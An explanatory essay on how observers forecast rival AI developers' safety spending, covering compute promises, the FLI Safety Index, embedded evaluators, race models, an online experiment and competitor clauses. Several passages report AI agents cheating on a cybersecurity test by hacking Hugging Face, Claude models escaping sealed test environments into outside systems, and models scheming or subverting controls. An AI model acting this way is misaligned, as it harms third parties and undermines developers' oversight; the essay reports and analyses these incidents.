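# Forecasting how much rival AI developers will invest in safety, and the biases in those forecasts

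## What safety effort is and how much of it outsiders can see

Companies that build advanced AI systems, and the researchers, investors and governments who watch them, form expectations about how much rival developers will spend on safety. These expectations can change what a company does. A developer that expects its rivals to cut corners has a reason to do the same, since care takes time and delay may lose it the lead. That pressure is weaker if it expects them to be careful. The accuracy of these forecasts therefore matters, as does any bias towards suspicion or trust, but both are hard to study because outsiders can't see most of a company's safety effort.

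Suppose a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, estimates that 5% of OpenAI's computing power goes to safety. She has friends at OpenAI and has read its reports, but nobody outside OpenAI can check her estimate. It also isn't clear that she and an OpenAI employee would count the same things. Both would include the experiments of alignment researchers, who try to make models pursue what their developers intend. They might disagree about the chips that screen ChatGPT conversations for dangerous requests, or about a training run that teaches a model to refuse such requests and also makes it more pleasant to use. If the employee counts all of that and answers 15%, the gap looks like distrust on her side, but the two may just be classifying the same chips differently.

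The developers discussed most often are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are the other large American developers. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai are Chinese, and Mistral is French. They count as rivals here because they compete with each other to build the most capable systems.

Safety effort means the inputs a developer gives to making its AI systems safe (money, staff, computing power and time) and the safety practices it follows, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or holding back a release. It doesn't include results, such as how often the models cause harm or how well they withstand attempts to misuse them. People often infer effort from results, but the inference can fail in either direction. A developer might double its safety staff and still release models that cause harm, or test very little and release models that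 cause none.

### Computing power, money and staff

The best-known public figure for computing power devoted to safety is a promise OpenAI made in 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team, led by OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, that had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate to this work 20% of the computing power it had secured as of the announcement in July 2023.

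Under that wording, the 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI held in July 2023, so the promise became a smaller share of the total as the company added chips. If its computing power had grown tenfold over the four years, the promised amount would have been 2% of the new total. OpenAI also did not say how it would spread the promised computing power over the four years. It could have kept the promise by supplying equal amounts each year, or by supplying a little in the first three years and most of it in the last.

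Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that his team had at times struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to products, and OpenAI dissolved the team that same month. Days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Their account fits Leike's, and together the two make a fairly strong case that the team got much less than it expected, but neither gives a percentage. Without an accounting from OpenAI, there is no number to score forecasters against, even though this was the most specific public commitment a developer has made on safety computing power. Even a full accounting would have covered only one team and missed safety work elsewhere in the company.

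Developers have a commercial reason to limit what outsiders can see of their safety effort. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company cannot share publicly. A rival who learned how Anthropic divides its chips between safety and other work would also learn something about how soon Anthropic's next model is coming.

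The latest public dollar figure comes from an arrangement between Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. Comparing this with Anthropic's revenue would give a poor estimate of the share of its spending that goes to safety. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) relays a report that Anthropic's annual revenue had reached $47 billion by May 2026, which would put the share at a bit over 0.4%. But revenue is not spending, the $1 billion is an expected minimum, and it may leave out the salaries of safety researchers already on the payroll. A rival with a looser definition of safety could also announce twice as much and do less safety work.

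Figures for staff are even weaker. Tom's Guide repeats a claim from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people work on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) and fewer than 200 work specifically on AI safety, which would make safety about 1% of the field. The estimate is close to useless for a forecast about a particular rival because it doesn't distinguish one developer from another. It also comes from a documentary, and it depends on who counts as working "specifically" on safety. An engineer who spends half her week building monitoring tools could be counted or left out.

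### Counting published research

Published research is one part of safety effort that outsiders can count. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. He used a language model, Gemini Flash, to assign each title probabilities of being about safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve to each company's results over time.

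The trends did not match the companies' reputations. Finke's social circle ranked Anthropic first for the resources it gives to making AI go well, with OpenAI and DeepMind tied for second. In the data, OpenAI's safety share was rising, DeepMind's was rising slightly, and Anthropic's was falling, a trend he called very robust. He also warned that the companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, and he said he was accurately measuring something with a doubtful connection to what he wanted to know.

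Commenters found faults in the count. One pointed out that it left out many of Anthropic's safety posts, which appear only on a separate alignment site. Another noted that DeepMind publishes a great deal of science unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers its safety share. Finke himself raised the problem that a blog post on a company's front page takes a different amount of work from a paper in an index.

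The most serious objection is that developers publish little of their work on frontier models, the most capable ones. They rarely release research that would help a competitor improve such models, but they can often share safety findings without harm. Finke replied that he would have expected successful results to be published after about six months, and the commenter answered that most are not.

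A little algebra shows how much this matters. Let *s* be the true share of a developer's research that goes to safety, *p* the fraction of its safety work that it publishes, and *q* the fraction of its other work that it publishes. The share an outsider sees is then

published share = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*)

Suppose a developer puts 20% of its research into safety (*s*), publishes three quarters of that (*p*), and publishes one sixteenth of the rest (*q*). Safety then makes up 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05), or 75%, of the research outsiders see. The next year the developer raises *s* to 25% but also starts writing publicly about its products, which raises *q* to a quarter. The visible safety share falls to 50%, even though the true share rose. Finke offered much the same explanation for Anthropic's decline, suggesting that the product side of the company may simply have become more vocal. A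 reader who knew *p* and *q* could correct for the distortion, but those are as private as *s*.

### Grading practices

Outsiders can see more of a company's safety practices than of its safety budget. The fullest attempt to compare practices across companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies, with evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026 and organised under 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators range from whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities to whether it protects whistleblowers. Most of the evidence came from public technical reports, policies, benchmark scores and journalism. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey about matters companies seldom disclose, such as their dealings with outside testers.

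Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the domains they knew. The institute set no weights for the indicators, so a reviewer could let one indicator largely determine a domain's grade. The institute converted the letter grades to numbers on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0, averaged the reviewers' scores within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

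| Developer | Score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- | F | No |
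| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | No |

The ordering at the top is believable, and the reviewers gave specific reasons for it. They credited OpenAI with the broadest coverage of risks and Anthropic with strong tests of whether its models scheme against their developers. They also found that no company had run a controlled trial on the flagship models the institute looked at to measure how much the model helps a person cause serious harm. Almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing relates to its own staff's use of a model, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use.

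Among the lower-scoring companies, it is difficult to tell weak safety practice from a failure to disclose. The five companies that answered the survey have the five highest scores. Companies with more to report may be more willing to answer, but answering also raises the score directly, because one of the 37 indicators is whether the company completed the survey. xAI fell from a D to an F in the first edition for which it did not respond. Reviewers had other reasons to mark it down, including reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of minors, and the institute had just added an indicator for serious incidents. The published grades don't show how much of the fall reflects a change in xAI's conduct. Reviewers also disagreed about how to interpret missing evidence. In judging the whistleblowing records of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others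 noted that nobody had reported any retaliation there either.

The institute acknowledges most of these limits. It says it cannot independently verify what companies claim and often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice. The grades also contain almost no information about inputs, which limits their use in forecasting a rival's effort. A company could earn a C+ for risk assessment with a very large safety budget or with a modest one spent well. The evidence stops in early June, before the incidents and promises of the second half of 2026.

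Outsiders can see whether a model is on sale, but a delayed release may have little to do with the developer's caution. Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 with added safeguards in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension on national security grounds. Someone who measured caution by weeks off the market would wrongly credit Anthropic for the government's decision. A delay caused by a chip shortage, or by a product that wasn't good enough yet, would look the same from outside.

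### Results as evidence of effort

Results are more public, especially bad ones. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed test environments and entered outside organisations' systems. The largest recent count of incidents comes from a lawsuit. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a loss of control.

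That number comes from a plaintiff, and the two sides will presumably dispute what counts as an incident. Even if it is exactly right, it doesn't allow a comparison with a rival, because the number of incidents a company finds depends on how hard it looks. A developer that monitors all its agents and reports every escape will have a longer list than one that monitors a tenth of them. More safety effort can therefore produce a worse public record, at least for a time. Safety benchmark scores avoid this problem, but the Future of Life Institute advises readers to treat them as a floor, because a model can pass the tests and still do harm in use.

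### Evaluators inside the companies

All these measures depend on what a developer chooses to release, or can't hide. In September 2026 two developers promised something closer to inspection. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that leading developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with desks, badges and company laptops, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. Sam Altman of OpenAI called it a great idea and said his company would follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

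The argument for placing outside testers inside AI companies is that danger can arise well before a model's release. Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. A company's staff may also use a model long before the public does. And much of the risk depends on the monitoring and rules around the model, which testers cannot examine if they see only the model.

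On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-level access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the team has six people, with company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish without Anthropic's approval. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic can ask for cuts only in narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture, and METR may tell readers what kind of material it has removed and whether it agrees. METR was then the only evaluator with access on these terms. Others, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's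 permission to publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, is an example of what publication can look like in practice. It examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. For this assessment Anthropic could redact anything non-public, which is broader than the categories reported in October, so it may not be a fair test of the new terms. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ..." They are therefore meant to withhold information from readers such as an OpenAI researcher who wants to forecast Anthropic's conduct.

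OpenAI moved later and promised less. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay on site to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR intends to search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) for misbehaviour that the company missed. Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* noted that Apollo gave no start date, and at the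 end of November the public accounts still described most of this work as yet to come.

Apollo's terms for publication are the most detailed. Apollo plans two public reports, according to the passages quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes the point some other way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so.

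Critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, think this falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees at all. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, said the company overpromised in September and wants to walk the promise back quietly. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz seems about right that the programme is welcome but does not meet the commitment.

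Even the full version would be of limited help to the researcher with the question about computing power. The assessments announced at OpenAI cover how its models behave and whether its monitoring works, but they don't count chips, staff or dollars. METR's wider access at Anthropic might let its team see such numbers, but the team might not be able to publish them because Anthropic regards computing power as commercially sensitive.

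### Settling and scoring a forecast

Outsiders may find it hard to establish what happened even when an event is widely reported. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Dent (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, as did other outlets. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web and ETV Bharat, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain.

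According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now hold the responsibility, divided by subject. Nobody seems to have lost a job over it. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Other outlets carried the story, but their coverage adds little evidence because they were repeating that newspaper's reporting.

Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks, which would be a real loss if risks in different subjects interact. OpenAI could reply that one executive does. Specialists who sit among the researchers they are supposed to check might catch problems sooner, or might find it harder to object. The name on the organisation chart doesn't show whether OpenAI's safety effort fell. An outsider would need to know how many people did this work before and after the change, how much computing power they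 had, and whether any of them could still stop a release.

People who run forecasting questions deal with disputes like this by fixing a rule in advance. Settling a question by that rule once the facts are known is called resolution. For example, the question "Will OpenAI dissolve its Preparedness team before September 2026?" resolves yes if a report in a major newspaper suffices, but no if the rule requires confirmation from OpenAI. Naming a document as the authority doesn't always prevent disputes. The Future of Life Institute's tables give OpenAI a C overall, while the text of the same publication gives it a C+. The cut-offs that fit the other eight companies imply a C, but a question asking whether OpenAI would get "at least a C+" would still have started an argument.

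The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who had put 70% on the dissolution would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 under the newspaper rule and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 under the confirmation rule. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would score 0.25 under either rule, so the choice of rule alone determines whether she beats an ignorant guess.

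A single score also can't show whether a forecaster is biased. Bias is error in the same direction across many forecasts, while random error goes in both directions and tends to cancel out. Suppose the true share of a rival's computing power going to safety is 10%, and two groups of five people estimate it. The first group answers 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18. The second answers 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6. The first group's average is 10, so its answers are widely scattered but unbiased. The second group's average is 5, a bias of five points against the rival. Yet the second group has the lower average squared error, 25.4 against 32, because squaring gives so much weight to the first group's two largest errors, from the answers 2 and 18. Forecasters can therefore agree and still be biased, and asking more people of the same kind would not reduce the bias.

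The same arithmetic works for probabilities. If a group gives an average probability of 60% to a long list of predictions that rivals will drop some safeguard, and 40% of those predictions come true, the group was 20 points too pessimistic. But this calculation requires someone to know the 40%, just as the earlier one required someone to know the 10%. Forecasting questions about safety teams and computing power avoid this problem only where a public event can stand in for the private quantity. Where there is no such event, the remaining option is to score people's answers against each other's.

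## The case for expecting rivals to cut safety

Outsiders who can't observe a rival's safety effort have to infer it from what the company says about its values or from what it stands to gain and lose. Pessimists argue that gains and losses are the better guide, because caution takes time and computing power from every competitor to some degree, and a statement of values doesn't reduce how much it requires.

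A rival may cut safety work even if its leaders care about safety. Suppose its chief executive sincerely wants to test a new AI system for three months before release, but believes that a competitor will release a similar system next month and that customers and investors will flock to whoever is first. Three months of testing might then protect nobody, because people would already be using the less careful company's product. So she might cut the testing to three weeks. Jan Leike's complaint that safety had taken a back seat to products at OpenAI fits this argument, though it is one man's account of one company.

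### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned the argument into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. Each has a capability *c*, which reflects its talent and resources, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

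A weak team can therefore beat a strong one by being reckless. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.5 scores 0.4. It loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.1, which scores 0.5 and has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its system works, and 0 if anyone's system causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity, from 0 to 1. A team with zero enmity doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity could simply measure how much business the loser expects to lose, without any hatred involved. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) gives the winner's expected payoff as *s*, its own safety level, and each loser's as (1 − *e*) times that level.

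Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice takes only a few lines to derive. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability, and suppose the leader picks safety *s*₁. If the follower accepts defeat, it expects

(1 − *e*)*s*₁.

To win, the follower has to make up the gap by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ. It would rather not take more risk than necessary, so it would choose a safety level just under *s*₁ − Δ, and that number is also its expected payoff. Undercutting the leader therefore pays when

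*s*₁ − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*₁, or equivalently *s*₁ > Δ/*e*.

The leader can set its safety level as high as Δ/*e*, the capability gap divided by enmity, without giving the follower a reason to undercut it. If Δ/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can choose complete safety. With a gap of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. If the gap shrinks to 0.1, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. The leader fears disaster equally in both cases, so a forecaster who knew only its attitude to risk couldn't distinguish them.

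### When the leader misjudges its rival

Now suppose the leader gets the gap wrong. The true gap is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, as before. The follower knows the true gap and sees the leader's safety level before it chooses its own. Applying the formula to different estimates gives these results:

| Leader's estimate of the gap | Leader's safety level | Winner | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff |
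|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Leader | 60% | 0.40 |
| 0.39 | 0.78 | Leader | 22% | 0.78 |
| 0.40 (correct) | 0.80 | Leader | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.41 | 0.82 | Follower | 58% | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | Follower | 40% | 0.30 |

A leader who thinks the follower is much closer than it is triples the chance of disaster by trying to hold off a challenge that wasn't coming. But a leader who thinks the follower is even slightly further behind than it is loses the race. When the leader estimates 0.41, the follower finds it just worthwhile to undercut the leader on safety, and wins with a safety level of about 0.42.

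This lopsidedness is a good argument for pessimism, at least from the leader's point of view. The leader loses almost nothing if it underestimates its lead by a hundredth, but loses most of its payoff if it overestimates by the same amount. A leader who isn't sure of the gap should therefore act as though the rival is somewhat closer than its best guess, but that best guess should still be 0.4. Someone who sees only the leader's conduct might wrongly conclude that it thinks its lead is small.

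The leader can also be right about the gap but wrong about the follower's safety, which is the forecast that matters most here. If the leader expects the follower to take no precautions, it has to cut its own safety to 0.4 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster is again 60%. That forecast would be strange, because a follower that won with no precautions would be certain to cause a disaster. But the follower loses the race whether it is careful or reckless, so the leader wouldn't learn from the result that its forecast was wrong.

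Emery, Park and Trager (2022) use the Manhattan Project as a historical example in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the US government to delay for more calculations and tests. Emery and colleagues say the project pressed on partly because the Americans were uncertain how much progress Germany had made. Citing Daniel Ellsberg, they add that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Fear of a rival therefore can't fully explain the risk-taking, and a forecaster who considered only the state of the race would have expected more caution near the end.

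### When knowing more makes the race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues found that better information about rivals can make everyone less safe, even though it prevents mistakes like those in the table. They compared races in which teams know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or every team's. They assumed capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum µ. A high µ means capability matters a lot more than cutting corners.

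For two teams, their formulas give the following results, where *x* is a team's own capability:

| | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's safety level (at most 1) | µ/2*e* | *x*/(1 + *e*) | Δ/*e* |
| Chance of disaster, µ = 2 and *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Chance of disaster, µ = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

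In both examples, the risk is lowest when teams don't know their positions in the race, and Armstrong and colleagues found that this holds in general. A team that doesn't know its position can't tell whether cutting safety would change the result, so it has less reason to try than a team that knows it is weak. When all the teams know each other's positions, the danger comes from close races, because a leader with a rival right behind it can't take many precautions without losing its lead.

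Of the other two conditions, secrecy between rivals looks safer when capability matters a lot, and openness can look safer when capability matters little and enmity is low. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. As µ rises, the chance of that falls faster than the chance of a close finish.

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, and when they know every team's capability. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer, because the winner of a larger race is less likely to be weak.

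Emery and colleagues argue that the case against openness depends on an extreme assumption in the original model, that a team with the slightest edge in its score is certain to win. Their version adds luck and varies how much a small edge improves a team's chances, which they call the decisiveness of the race. When teams share information about their capabilities, rivals who learn they are far apart can relax, but those who learn they are close cut corners on safety. Sharing is more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness is high. At more moderate levels, the relaxing effect outweighs the corner-cutting, and openness is often safer.

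That makes it doubtful that the original result applies to AI companies. The leading developers have overtaken one another many times, so a small lead at any one moment doesn't seem to decide who wins. Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, which makes matters worse. Teams that are behind tend to cut more corners, and every team has some incentive to rely on the others' precautions. Forecasters who accept this should worry most about developers trailing the frontier.

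### Where the payoffs come from

Armstrong and colleagues assumed their payoffs rather than estimating them from any company's accounts or decisions. In their model, safety always slows development, no customer prefers a safer product, no regulator punishes a careless one, and the race has a single finish line. If any of these assumptions is badly wrong for AI, the formula could give the wrong safety level even if developers respond to incentives exactly as they do in the model.

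Bova and colleagues show that a windfall clause can raise safety levels. Under such a clause, every developer promises to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Losing the race is then less bad for a developer, which affects behaviour in the same way as lower enmity. Their formula multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*), where τ is the share pledged and *w* runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the companies value the causes less. If they pledge half and *w* is 0.4, an enmity of 0.5 falls to about 0.31. With a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety level then rises from 0.4 to 0.64.

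The companies and the people running them are the same before and after the agreement. That supports the advice to weigh incentives above stated values, but it also means competition alone isn't enough reason to expect safety cuts. A forecaster also needs some idea of how close the race is and how much the loser stands to lose.

### When developers disagree about what safety costs

Two developers can want the same level of safety and spend very different amounts on it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their computing power between safety and performance, and who may disagree about how much safety a given amount produces. In a simplified version with performance held fixed, the odds against a developer causing a disaster are *A* times the square root of the computing power it devotes to safety, and the developers disagree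 about *A*.

Suppose the true value of *A* is 10, and both developers want odds of 10 to 1 against disaster. The developer that estimates *A* correctly spends 1 unit on safety. The other thinks *A* is 20, so it spends a quarter of a unit and believes it has reached the same odds. Its real odds are 5 to 1, which means a 17% chance of disaster instead of 9%. The first developer may conclude that its rival doesn't care about safety, when in fact the rival thinks safety costs less than it does. The forecast of low spending would be right, but trying to persuade the rival that disasters are bad wouldn't help.

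Jensen and colleagues use their model to ask which developer a government should help with cheaper computing power. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the developers disagree very strongly about how expensive safety is, the government should help the one that thinks it is expensive. If they disagree less, helping that developer can be worse than helping its competitor.

They find something similar when developers disagree about how bad a disaster would be. Their explanation for this case is that helping the more cautious developer pushes its rival to cut corners on safety to keep up, and the cautious developer may not be able to compensate. So a forecaster shouldn't assume that a race gets safer whenever its most careful competitor gains ground.

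Jensen and colleagues checked these claims numerically at many settings but didn't prove them. The developers in their model also know each other's beliefs perfectly, so the model can't represent the mistake in the example, in which one developer misreads why another spends little.

### An experiment with a two-player race

Models can show what people would do if they followed certain incentives, but it takes an experiment to see whether they do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* and put them in pairs, with each person playing a company in a technology race. Some failed a comprehension test or dropped out, and the main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

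In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player one step forward and Unsafe moved her one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the opponent did. Each round after the fifth had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything she had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game, multiplied by the share of rounds in which she had chosen Unsafe. In the 60% version, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

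A player's best choice could depend heavily on her forecast of the opponent. Fernández Domingos and Han calculated the expected earnings of players who always choose Safe or always choose Unsafe. In the 90% version, the points are:

| | Opponent always Safe | Opponent always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 12.2 | 6.8 |

A player who expects a safe opponent should be safe, but expecting an unsafe opponent makes it slightly better to be unsafe. Yet two unsafe players earn about a ninth of what two safe players earn. Real players could change course during the game, which complicates the calculation.

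Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported none of them. They expected safer play when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions. They also measured each player's taste for risk with a choice of gambles before the race and expected it to predict choices in the race, but it didn't.

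Players in the 10% version, which was added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The lower risk may explain this, but the group also differed in other ways. About 69% of them were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% version.

The result most relevant to forecasting is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. For players who had just chosen Safe themselves, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe choice, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. This result came from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they hadn't specified in advance.

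The evidence is weaker in the statistical model that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline. In that model, the odds are only 1.3 times as high, and the p-value is 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. This makes the finding less secure but doesn't refute it, because the pair baselines may have absorbed some of the players' real reactions to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that the association may not be causal, since each choice reflects the whole history of the game.

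The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is even weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the p-value was 0.113 or 0.048 depending on whether the analysis accounted for first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

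The experiment can't show whether people forecast their rivals badly, because Fernández Domingos and Han didn't ask for forecasts during play. Afterwards, they asked each player in one free-text question whether she had expected her competitor to choose Safe or Unsafe more often, but they don't report the answers and are leaving them out of the data they release. A player who switched to Unsafe after her opponent did may have been revising her forecast, retaliating, or just copying. If players had stated before each round how likely their opponent was to choose Unsafe, one could compare those probabilities with the opponents' choices and see whether players expected too much unsafe play.

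The players' situation was also very different from an AI developer's. Their average age was 28, the top prize was £2, and a setback hurt only the winner. An AI developer's decision involves many people, some of whom can object or resign, and a serious accident would harm outsiders. The experiment makes it more plausible that competitors respond to each other's visible risk-taking, but it provides little evidence of how often developers take such risks.

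### Competitor clauses

Some developers' safety policies contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer relax a safeguard because of what a rival has done. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found explicit or implicit versions at at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published a safety policy by October 2025. Developers revise these policies often. Anthropic, for example, changed its commitment on pausing in February 2026. The 2025 wording therefore shows how such clauses work but may not match what the companies now promise.

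In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, it would also push for regulation in the United States. Its first policy, from 2023, contemplated loosening restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments.

OpenAI's clause, introduced in April 2025, allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a highly capable system without comparable ones, provided the adjustment did "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI also promised to announce any change and to remain more protective than the rival.

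Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but kept a provision that it might adjust its security level if a model was no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

These clauses are good evidence for the pessimistic view, because in them companies name a rival's conduct as a reason to relax their own safeguards. But the clauses don't require companies to cut safety, and they have a reasonable justification. If a dangerous capability is already available elsewhere with few protections, one more company's restrictions may not prevent much harm.

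Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can usually tell whether a rival's system is as capable as it seems and has weaker safeguards, since rivals keep many safeguards confidential. Anthropic had trouble establishing whether even its own model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed a capability threshold. A company that judged its rival correctly might still not be justified in cutting its own safeguards, because some harms grow with the number of users, as when two chatbots that give dangerous health advice hurt more people than one would.

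The clauses also make a company sensitive to its worst impression of any rival. A developer with five careful competitors might have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that any given one has weak safeguards. If those errors are independent, it has a 41% chance of misjudging at least one.

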